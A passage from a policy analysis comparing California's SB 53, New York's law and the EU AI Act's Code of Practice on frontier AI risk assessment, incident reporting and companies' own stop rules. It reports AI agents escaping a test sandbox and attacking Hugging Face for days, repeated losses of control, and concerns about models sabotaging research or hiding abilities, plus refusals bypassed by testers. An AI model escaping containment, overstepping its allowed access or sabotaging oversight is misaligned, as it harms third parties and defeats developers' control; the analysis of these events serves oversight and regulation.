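| Assessment of the model | Day 60 | Before release on day 60 |
| Result reaches the regulator | No separate duty, but the regulator can read the public report on day 60 | Day 60, or day 81 with a permitted delay and an interim report |
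| Result reaches the public | Day 60, in summary | No fixed date, and only where necessary |
| Summary of risk from internal use | Up to three months after the previous summary, so perhaps day 90 | No separate document, but the Model Report covers how the company has used the model |

The framework deadline will rarely be a problem in Europe, because a company with earlier models on the market will already have a framework. If it notified the Commission on day 0, it would need one by day 28.

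Now suppose that on day 20 the executives set the launch for day 60, sign contracts with several large customers and book the computing capacity. Testing for dangerous capabilities starts on day 21. On day 50 the testers find that the model could give a novice expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The company redacts the details from their report and publishes it with the model on day 60.

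This company has met every deadline in California and New York. It made its decision on day 20, before it had any findings about the model, and by the time the findings reached the executives, changing the plan would have been expensive. NOAA lost *Metcalf v. Daley* over much the same sequence, because it signed an agreement with the Makah before it studied the whale hunt. Under SB 53, the date of a contract does not matter. The company would be in breach only if its own framework promised that the assessment would come before the launch decision, or if the published report misled people about the risk.

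In Europe, the executives could hold the same meeting on day 20, but they could not treat it as the final decision. Before release, they would need the full assessment and a finding that the risks were acceptable. At the time of the meeting, they would probably have some results from the lighter evaluations during training, but they would not have the main finding. The contracts would still push them towards a favourable conclusion on day 59. The Code does not stop a company from signing contracts before it has finished its assessment.

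A change to the framework can also reach the public late. A large developer in California or New York has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. It could drop a test its framework required, release a model without that test 20 days later, and tell the public about the change 10 days after that. A reader of the release report might notice the missing test but would not necessarily know that the developer had required it. Under the Code, the AI Office would see the new version within five business days of its confirmation.

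### Training and internal use

A company often makes risky decisions about a model before releasing it. By then it has already chosen to train the model, and its staff may have used it for months.

SB 53 does not require a risk finding before training. A large developer needs a framework once it starts training a frontier model, and the framework has to cover the security of unreleased weights, but the company does not have to predict what the model will be able to do. The EU Code goes a little further by requiring signatories to estimate in their frameworks when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to explain their assumptions. This gives the AI Office some warning about a model that does not exist yet, but it is a forecast for the company's whole line of models, not an assessment required before a particular training run.

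For internal use, California relies on the company's framework and on confidential summaries. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments when it decides to use a model "extensively" internally, and how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 does not define "extensively". The term presumably covers a model that writes code for every engineer but not a trial in one department, and the company makes the first judgment on the many cases in between.

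A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The word "any" means that this clause does not itself require an assessment, so a developer that has done none under its framework has no summary to send.

The schedule doesn't depend on the model's progress. If the company in the example sent a summary just before day 0 and its staff started using the new model on day 1, the next summary would be due around day 90. The office could learn about the risks of internal use a month after the public started using the model.

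The office's role with these documents is also unclear. SB 53 requires the office to review the incident reports that developers submit and to publish an annual summary of them, and allows it to pass the reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government. The office has no matching duty or power for the internal-use summaries, for which SB 53 mainly requires it to limit access to staff who need to know. Secrecy may well make companies more candid, and a file of such summaries could help officials understand the risks over several years, but it can do little to affect a decision that the company has already made.

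New York's summaries are also due every three months. The EU Code has no quarterly summary, but signatories describe in the Model Report how they have used the model so far, including to build or check other models. The AI Office receives that account at release, after the internal use has already happened.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its unreleased models could exploit vulnerable software. The models got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own. The immediate damage was limited, but observers called the incident the first real case of the loss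 of control that AI researchers had long worried about.

California later gave its own account in a lawsuit, but no court has yet tested its allegations. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of AI agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and that, by its own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

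SB 53's release deadlines did not apply because OpenAI had not released the models. That left the duty to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. Pho noted that the state said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold.

The attack looks very much like conduct that SB 53 lists under catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. But most kinds of reportable incident require harm that has already happened, either on a catastrophic scale or as a death or injury, and nobody reported such harm at Hugging Face.

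The remaining category, deception of the developer, leaves a little room for argument. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, but OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability, which is not obviously the same as testing whether they would deceive OpenAI. But the deception must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a developer can easily argue that a limited attack on one company does not meet that standard.

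The internal-use summaries may not cover the gap. SB 53 does not define internal use, and a company could reasonably think that testing a model comes before using it. Even if internal use includes testing, OpenAI could have assessed the risk that its models would attack somebody during testing and reported it in a quarterly summary that reached the state after the attack.

Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's within days, and none of these events triggered the California law, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The Office of Emergency Services need not mention any of them in its first annual summary of incidents, due on 1 January 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide for themselves how, when and what to report after such a breakout. Singer, Ziosi and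 colleagues, whose Carnegie Endowment report is broadly sympathetic to SB 53, also conclude that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

European law does better here. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the Act, but warns that future incidents may not be. Under the Code, a signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, even if nobody was injured. The limit is two days for disruption of critical infrastructure. New York's limit will be 72 hours, but its law uses California's definitions, so a faster deadline would not have helped with an incident outside them.

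California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has had to pursue OpenAI by other means. His office was already investigating the company when it served a subpoena, which Duball reported on 2 October 2026 in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In mid-November he sued. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53, although lawyers can use an unfair competition claim to raise breaches of other statutes. The state also alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. If that is accurate, the state still lacked, four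 months after the attack, the kind of record that an early reporting duty might have produced.

### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August 2026, a month after it disclosed the attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed. It wanted the state's rules to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law.

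OpenAI made two main requests. It wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models could not get around a company's internal security controls.

In the wording Constantin quotes, OpenAI narrowly defined the incidents developers would have to watch for as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. This definition closely fits the attack on Hugging Face, but it would not cover a test showing that a model can help make a biological weapon. It also seems to leave out attacks on the developer's own systems, such as the one California alleges, in which OpenAI's experimental agents compromised the company's internal infrastructure and gained administrator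 access. The cybersecurity request might cover such attacks, depending on how legislators wrote it.

The word "could" improves on the current definitions, most of which apply only after somebody has been hurt. A company would have to watch for dangerous conduct during testing, so its managers would have some findings about a model's behaviour long before release and could take them into account on day 20. This would improve release decisions, even though OpenAI proposed it in response to a failure in testing.

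Monitoring would do less to inform the decision to run a test, because a monitor shows what a model is doing after the test has begun. A rule like NEPA's would require the company to assess beforehand what the model might do if it escaped, and to have the people who approve the test read that assessment. OpenAI's cybersecurity request addresses the same danger by making escape harder. Neither that request nor the monitoring request included a duty to assess the risk first. The recommendations that Governor Newsom ordered in September could address such a duty, but his order does not change SB 53's deadlines.

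## Whether developers are bound by their own conditions for stopping

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. This gives California an indirect way to discourage a release, although the law does not require developers to hold back dangerous models. If a company's framework includes a *stop rule*, a provision that bars it from going ahead under stated conditions, the Attorney General can sue the company for going ahead anyway. Because companies write their own rules, a company with a vague rule faces little risk of a penalty.

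### How company policy became enforceable

The first of these frameworks appeared in September 2023, when no law required one. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write them, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. At the time, a company that broke its framework could expect bad press. Since 1 January 2026, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" has also risked a civil penalty in California.

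SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must cover and leaves the contents to the company. None of the ten topics is a condition for stopping, so a company can cover them all thoroughly, including its review before deployment, without committing to withhold any model. In the terms of environmental law, the state imposes a procedural duty, and the company has a substantive one only if it imposes that duty on itself.

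It is also unclear how much of a company's writing counts as its framework. The California Legislature defined a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. A company could publish a cautious document for California and put its more ambitious promises in a separate policy presented as a statement of intent. The Attorney General could reply that the definition covers both, and courts must construe SB 53 liberally. Promises about smaller harms, such as fraud or biased answers, probably fall outside the definition.

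### Three companies with the same finding

Suppose three fictional large developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, differ only in their frameworks. Like the company in the earlier example, each plans a release for day 60 and finds on day 50 that its model can give expert-level help with weapons.

Alder has written that it will not release a model with this ability until outside testers have tried and failed to get around its safeguards and obtain the help. If Alder launches on day 60 without that test, it breaks its framework, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. Alder's transparency report must also summarise the steps it took to meet the framework's requirements, so Alder must either reveal the missing test or hide it and risk a second violation for misleading the public.

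For Alder, SB 53 goes further than NEPA, which lets an agency accept a harm it has properly studied. But Alder's own staff still decide whether the model's help is "expert-level", and they could judge a result near that threshold either way. To win in court, the Attorney General would have to show that Alder misjudged the result by its own standard or never applied that standard.

Birch has written in its framework that its senior leaders will review evidence of dangerous capabilities and "may consider" pausing a release. On day 52 the leaders meet for an hour, read the testers' summary and decide to go ahead. Birch has complied with its framework, which it would have breached only by skipping the meeting. A page of minutes would be enough to show that the meeting took place. Birch must still publish a summary of the finding with its model, except for anything it can justify redacting.

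Cedar has the same rule as Alder until its executives delete it on day 59. Cedar releases the model the next day. Because Cedar has 30 days to publish the change, its website may still show the old rule until day 89.

The statute doesn't settle whether Cedar broke the law. Cedar would argue that it must comply with its framework as it currently stands. The Attorney General could argue that the company has to write, follow and publish the same framework, so an unpublished text cannot replace a published one. Cedar's reading fits the 30-day clause better, since a grace period for publishing a change makes little sense if the change has no effect until it is published.

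The Attorney General has a stronger case on Cedar's transparency report. If Cedar describes on day 60 how it met its framework but doesn't mention that it deleted the stop rule, readers will assume that the published rule still applied. That looks materially misleading. Cedar can drop the stop rule and still avoid this problem by adding one awkward sentence to the report that discloses the change.

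The justification Cedar must publish with the change is not much of an obstacle either. SB 53 sets no standard for what counts as a good reason, and no official has to approve the one Cedar gives. Cedar could write that its competitors have already released comparable models. Legislators could close most of this gap by making a weaker framework take effect only some weeks after the company publishes it.

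### What companies have written about halting

METR's comparison covers the twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. METR recorded only whether a company had such a clause, and the clauses it quotes vary a great deal in strength, so these counts may overstate how many companies resemble Alder.

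| Company | Condition for stopping, December 2025 | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Will not deploy a model past a critical threshold until it has added appropriate safeguards | Which safeguards are appropriate |
| Microsoft | Will pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | How much mitigation is sufficient |
| Meta | Will not release a model in its "high" risk tier, and will stop developing one in its "critical" tier, unless it can bring the risk down | Which tier a model belongs in |
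| Google DeepMind | Accepts a model past a threshold "if, for example", mitigations have reduced the risk to an appropriate level | Which other grounds would also do |
| OpenAI | Will not deploy a "High" model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and will halt development at "Critical" until it has specified safeguards | Whether to accept the remaining risk |
| xAI | Deploys only if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | Which queries go into its test |
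| NVIDIA | Has mechanisms to pause development "when necessary" | When a pause is necessary |

Amazon and Microsoft come closest to Alder. Both state flatly that they will stop, although each relies on its own judgment of when its safeguards are good enough. Google DeepMind has more discretion because it may treat its protection of a model's weights as adequate if it matches the protection similar models receive, so lax security elsewhere could help justify its own.

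xAI gives the only numbers among the clauses on halting deployment, which makes its rule the easiest for an outsider to check. It has a second number, for honesty. xAI will deploy a model if it gives dishonest answers in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a benchmark that tests for lying. A model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass. Clear rules are easier to enforce than vague ones, but they can still be very permissive.

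In its framework, OpenAI promises to hold back a High model until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. Its internal Safety Advisory Group can find that safeguards are inadequate and recommend better ones, but the chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes "all final decisions, including accepting any residual risks". If the chief executive approved a launch over the group's objection, OpenAI could argue that it had followed its framework. The Attorney General would cite the promise to hold the model back, and a judge would have to decide which passage governs.

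Anthropic had the most detailed clause. Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, if the company could not put the required safeguards in place, its chief executive and a designated safety officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not do that either, Anthropic would withdraw the model and replace it with a less capable one. It also promised to pause training any comparable model until its security was good enough.

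KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported in July 2026 on the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates nine leading AI companies. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development as they approached certain red lines. Because the finding groups weakened promises with abandoned ones, it is weak evidence of how far any one company went. Still, all four were among the eight companies that METR credited with conditions for halting development.

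### How much the frameworks commit companies to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the same twelve companies' frameworks rather than only counting their clauses. The team, mostly from the research organisation SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. For each company on each criterion, the team gave a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

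The scores ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for Cohere, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer.

Stelling and colleagues measured young companies against industries with decades of practice, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural at this stage. They scored whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, so an 18 percent score does not mean that a company handles 18 percent of its risks. Other graders might also have scored the frameworks differently.

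A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51 percent, almost three times the median. Each of those practices appears in at least one company's framework, so other companies can't easily argue that they are impossible.

The study's finding on discretion is the most relevant to SB 53. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, often without making clear who has the final decision or a veto. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. Most of the industry's frameworks are therefore closer to Birch's than to Alder's. Stelling and colleagues also note that it remains legally unclear what would count as a company violating its own framework.

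SB 53 probably makes this slightly worse. Alder's promise exposes it to a lawsuit and Birch's does not, so a careful lawyer would advise Alder to adopt Birch's wording at its next yearly review. This could happen even if everyone at Alder cared as much about safety as before. Pressure from staff, customers, journalists and ratings like the Institute's discourages such a change, but that pressure existed before SB 53.

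Companies can reasonably defend loose wording because they are writing rules for abilities that no model yet has, and a rigid rule could stop a harmless model or miss a dangerous one. This is a good argument for flexibility about which tests to run and which safeguards to use, but a weaker one for leaving open whether a company will stop if no safeguard works.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

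Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. Its safety report for the model, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), described the release as the first launch the company was treating as High risk in cybersecurity.

OpenAI presented the High label as a precaution. The company had no definitive proof that the model could automate serious cyberattacks, but the model was the first to pass its warning thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In a test that simulated attacks on computer networks, the model succeeded in 80 percent of the scenarios, compared with 53 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that the label activated "the associated safeguards", and the dispute since then has been over which safeguards those were.

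According to the system card, OpenAI protected the model against hostile users by training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, and requiring some frequent users of the model's hacking abilities to verify their identity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI's framework also required protections against the model itself, in case it deceived its developers, sabotaged safety research or hid what it could do, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reports the allegation and the company's answer in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

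OpenAI denied any violation. It argued that its framework required the extra protections only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, citing indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. However, it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

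Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any doubt before the release.

The system card has evidence for both sides. OpenAI's testers thought the model's steady progress through multi-step attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But when Irregular, an outside security laboratory, tested it on multi-stage attacks, the model solved none of the challenges. Improved autonomy also doesn't necessarily mean the model reached a threshold, particularly when OpenAI had no settled way to measure one.

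Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found that the model was better at sabotaging AI research in a test setting than earlier models and human experts, though it seldom behaved deceptively. The missing protections concerned that kind of sabotage, so the dispute was about safety as well as documentation.

OpenAI may well have the better reading of its own framework, but the timing is troubling because it published that reading in the same document that announced the release. A company that can resolve an ambiguity in its own favour on launch day doesn't need to amend its framework the day before, as Cedar did, or even publish a justification.

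SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for a company that fails to comply with its own framework. A judge who read OpenAI's wording as the Midas Project does could therefore find a violation even if OpenAI had made an honest mistake, although the penalty depends on how severe the violation was.

No court has taken up the question, as far as is publicly known. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company need only adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it, change it as needed and not violate it.

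### A possible halt at OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 raised a harder question about the same framework. One of the models involved was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High in cybersecurity, and another was an unreleased model with greater abilities. Several AI safety experts thought that the attack met OpenAI's definition of Critical, its top level, as Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*

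A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. The models that attacked Hugging Face had worked for days, used at least one previously unknown flaw and broken into another company. Calvin thought this looked "awfully like" a Critical model. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if the attack didn't cross the Critical threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

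Johnston also thought that a plain reading put the models over the threshold, but he noted that OpenAI might disagree. The definition requires a model to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and OpenAI might argue that this requires the most serious kind, which give an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models were Critical. Its spokesperson promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers, overseen by the company's Safety and Security Committee.

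OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has *specified* safeguards that would meet its Critical standard. Specifying safeguards could take much less time than building them, but the framework also requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so a specification alone shouldn't be enough to restart work. However, OpenAI decides whether a model is Critical, and SB 53 does not require it to publish that decision for an unreleased model.

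California's SB 53 now requires OpenAI to follow its own framework, though the company still chooses what to put in it. Nolan's July article describes the framework as a voluntary commitment and not a legal requirement, which was true until the end of 2025. If the unreleased model was Critical by OpenAI's own definition and the company kept developing it without the promised safeguards, OpenAI probably broke SB 53, whether or not anybody had to report the attack.

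The attack also weakened OpenAI's argument from February that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need protections against its own misbehaviour because it lacked long-range autonomy. A model that attacks another company for days clearly has some long-range autonomy. Johnston asked where the safeguards were now.

### What a violation costs

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small relative to the revenue of the largest developers. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Even for a company that had just passed $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be 0.2 percent of a year's revenue.

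New York's maximum fine is also $1 million for a first violation and rises to $3 million for later ones, which is less than Anthropic's revenue for half an hour. Unlike European Union fines, which can grow with a company's turnover, the American caps are fixed.

The total could be higher, because SB 53 doesn't define what counts as a single violation. If Alder releases its model without the promised test and sells it for 90 days, a court might count one violation or one for each day. A company that also published a false account of its testing would commit a separate violation. The Attorney General could ask for a high count, but company lawyers are unlikely to worry much about that.

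SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. It does not let a court order a company to withdraw a model or delay a launch. Alder could therefore break its stop rule, pay the fine and keep selling the model. Under NEPA, by contrast, a judge can cancel the approval a project needs, and the project's developer has to wait.

The legislature seems to have deliberately left out a remedy for stopping a release, since the same Act lets courts issue injunctions to protect whistleblowers. If a developer punishes a safety employee for reporting a danger, the employee can ask a court for immediate relief. The court must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rule, and the order stays in force during an appeal.

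Besides the fine, a company that breaks a safety promise risks a public lawsuit, which could frighten customers and investors. It might pay a good deal to avoid one, but the risk depends on somebody outside the company finding out about the broken promise.

### Who would find out

An outsider can sometimes spot a breach by comparing a company's framework with its transparency report, as the Midas Project did, if the framework is specific and the report is candid. To keep reports candid, SB 53 bans misleading statements by a company about its catastrophic risks or about whether it follows its own framework.

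Employees can see much more, and SB 53 protects some of them if they tell the Attorney General that their company has violated the Act, including by breaking its own framework. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An Alder tester who learned on day 55 that the executives planned to launch without the outside test could write to the Attorney General at once, but an engineer on the product team who learned the same thing might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

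Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for these concerns, and the reports go to the company's officers and directors at least once a quarter. A quarterly report is too slow to affect a launch five days away, but it would make it hard for directors to claim later that nobody had told them. From 2027, the Attorney General will publish yearly anonymised summaries of whistleblower reports, which will give the public its first indication of how often employees use these protections.

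Illinois's yearly independent audits will add a professional check from 2028. An auditor checking whether a company followed its framework should catch Alder's missing test, and could compare the dates on which Cedar deleted its rule and released its model. The auditor would have little to report about Birch, because it did everything it had promised.

An audit might come months after Alder's launch, but it could still affect later releases. Executives who expect an auditor to read the minutes may take more care in the meeting, and an unfavorable audit could give the Attorney General evidence for a lawsuit.

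### California's enforcement so far

Attorney General Rob Bonta was preparing for this kind of work before the Hugging Face attack. In February 2026 he told Reuters that his office was building an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The office was then investigating xAI over sexualised images that its chatbot had made of people without their consent, a matter unrelated to frontier frameworks.

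The California Attorney General's office announced its subpoena to OpenAI in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), which also described broader monitoring of AI companies' compliance with California law. Neither the subpoena nor the monitoring led to a known penalty under SB 53.

Bonta's November lawsuit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which may have been chosen because their remedies differ from SB 53's. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the alleged unlawful practices and abate the nuisance. SB 53's penalty section cannot provide such orders. The state also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. SB 53's maximum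 is 400 times that sum, so the total would depend heavily on how many violations the court counted.

As part of its case, the state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. SB 53 also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but prosecutors would have to show that the statements concerned a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, or the company's compliance with its framework. Unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices without requiring that proof.

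The lawsuit also suggests how California might stop a release. SB 53 preserves the remedies available under other laws, and the Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones. If Alder were about to launch in breach of its framework, the Attorney General could argue that the launch was an unlawful practice and ask a court to block it. A judge might object that the legislature chose only fines for this violation. The state would also have to learn of the breach and get to court between day 50 and day 60, but Bonta's office took four months to sue over Hugging Face.

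## The European duty to reduce risk and decide whether to proceed

To block a launch by Alder, California would have to seek an order under a different law. European officials can already block a launch, and the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to reduce the risks as well as report them. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also promise not to release a model whose risks they find unacceptable. However, each company decides for itself what is unacceptable, and no official has to approve a model before it goes on sale.

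### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties. They must evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also "assess and mitigate" systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it from cyberattack.

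None of the American laws imposes a direct duty to mitigate. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so the company only has to use the safeguards it wrote there. Article 55 imposes the same duty to mitigate on every company it covers, however good or bad its framework is. The duty covers risks from developing a model, placing it on the market and using it, including the sources of those risks.

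Article 55 does not define an unacceptable level of risk or specify what a provider should do if its safeguards fail.

### If the safeguards fail

Suppose none of Alder's safeguards works, and a determined novice can still get expert-level help with a biological weapon from its model. Lawyers can argue either way about whether Article 55 lets Alder release the model, and the EU's Court of Justice has not ruled on the question.

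The best argument for a ban is that the risks a provider must mitigate include those that stem from "the placing on the market" of its model. If release creates a risk that no safeguard can reduce, the provider can still remove that risk by not releasing the model, so it cannot claim that mitigation was impossible.

One of the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, supports this reading. The recital, as reproduced with *Article 94* in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, lists restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model among the ways to enforce providers' obligations. It would be odd for officials to enforce a duty by taking a model off the market if the duty could never require a company to keep it off. But recitals only help judges interpret an EU law and can't add a duty that the articles leave out.

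On the other side, mitigating a risk ordinarily means making it less severe. A company that cuts a risk in half has mitigated it, even if the remaining risk is alarming. Legislators also wrote more explicit rules elsewhere in the Act that they did not include in Article 55. They banned some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. They also required providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to bring the remaining risk down to an acceptable level and complete a conformity assessment before sale.

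The enforcement provisions also suggest that legislators left the hard cases to officials. Under *Article 93*, as published online by the European Commission, the Commission "may request" that a provider withdraw a model "where necessary and appropriate". It would hardly need that discretion if every inadequately mitigated model were already illegal. The Commission may also request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover all general-purpose models, but that clause does not mention Article 55. For systemic risks, the Commission may request mitigation once an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

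The case against reading Article 55 as a general ban is stronger, mainly because the legislators clearly knew how to write one. Still, a duty to mitigate must have some force in the worst cases. If Alder released its model with no working safeguard, it would struggle to show that it had mitigated anything. If it had cut the risk sharply but some remained, it would probably have complied. Article 55 may well forbid the most reckless releases, but a company can't tell from the text which releases count as reckless.

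### The Code's stop rule

The Code of Practice gives its signatories a much clearer rule in Commitment 4 (Samwald et al.). Measure 4.1 covers how a signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.2 covers what it must do based on that decision.

Under Measure 4.1, the signatory sorts models into *risk tiers*, levels of danger that it defines mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The signatory must always use tiers for four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

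A model that reaches a high tier may still be acceptable to release once the signatory has put in place the safeguards its framework describes for that tier. The signatory must justify its criteria for each risk and for all the risks together. It must also include a safety margin, because testers may have missed an ability, the model may improve after testing, and users may find a way around the safeguards.

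Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing a model, making it available or using it "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable". If the risks are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must make them acceptable "prior to proceeding". It must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it "as necessary", add safeguards, and repeat the full assessment.

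The words "as necessary" give signatories some discretion. A signatory might restrict a model to a few vetted customers instead of withholding it, but only if the restriction reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

Most companies have written weaker rules for themselves. Birch's, for example, say that its leaders "may consider" a pause. To satisfy Measure 4.2, they would have to conclude that the risk was acceptable, not just discuss it, and Birch would have to give the AI Office a detailed justification, including the size of its safety margin.

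The rule also covers development and internal use. The more sensible reading is that the signatory judges each activity separately, because a literal reading might stop all work on a model after a bad test result, including the further training engineers often need to make it safer. A model might be too dangerous to sell to the public but still acceptable to train further in a well-guarded laboratory.

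### A model that fails and is tested again

Suppose Alder has signed the Code. To measure the danger of biological weapons, its testers ask novices to plan a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills, and count the share of steps they get right. Novices with only a search engine get 20 percent of the steps right.

Alder's framework places a model in a dangerous tier if novices who use it reach 50 percent. Alder allows a 10-point safety margin, so it treats 40 percent as the limit. It will release a model in this tier only if novices stay below 40 percent with the safeguards on, even when outside testers help them get around those safeguards.

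On day 50, novices using the model without safeguards score 55 percent. Alder can't release it on day 60 as planned. Alder must also define a higher tier, because the Code requires at least one that the model has not reached.

Alder first trains the model to refuse dangerous questions. The outside testers soon find wording that gets past the refusals, and with the testers' help the novices score 45 percent. That is below the line for the tier but above Alder's limit, which is set lower as a safety margin, so the model stays off the market.

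Next, Alder adds a filter that checks every question and answer, and it restricts advanced biology to researchers whose identity it has confirmed. On day 95 the novices score 26 percent. Before releasing the model, Alder still has to look for risks that it missed or created. For example, a thief who copied the model's weights could run it without the filter, so Alder also has to be satisfied with its security.

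In its Model Report, Alder must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. The AI Office would therefore see both the 55 percent and the 26 percent scores. It would also get at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, and could ask for more.

The finding has delayed the release by 35 days and limited who can use part of the model. If no safeguard had worked, Alder's executives could not have used Measure 4.2 to accept the remaining risk and go ahead. They could only have kept working on safeguards or kept the model off the market.

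### Who decides what is acceptable

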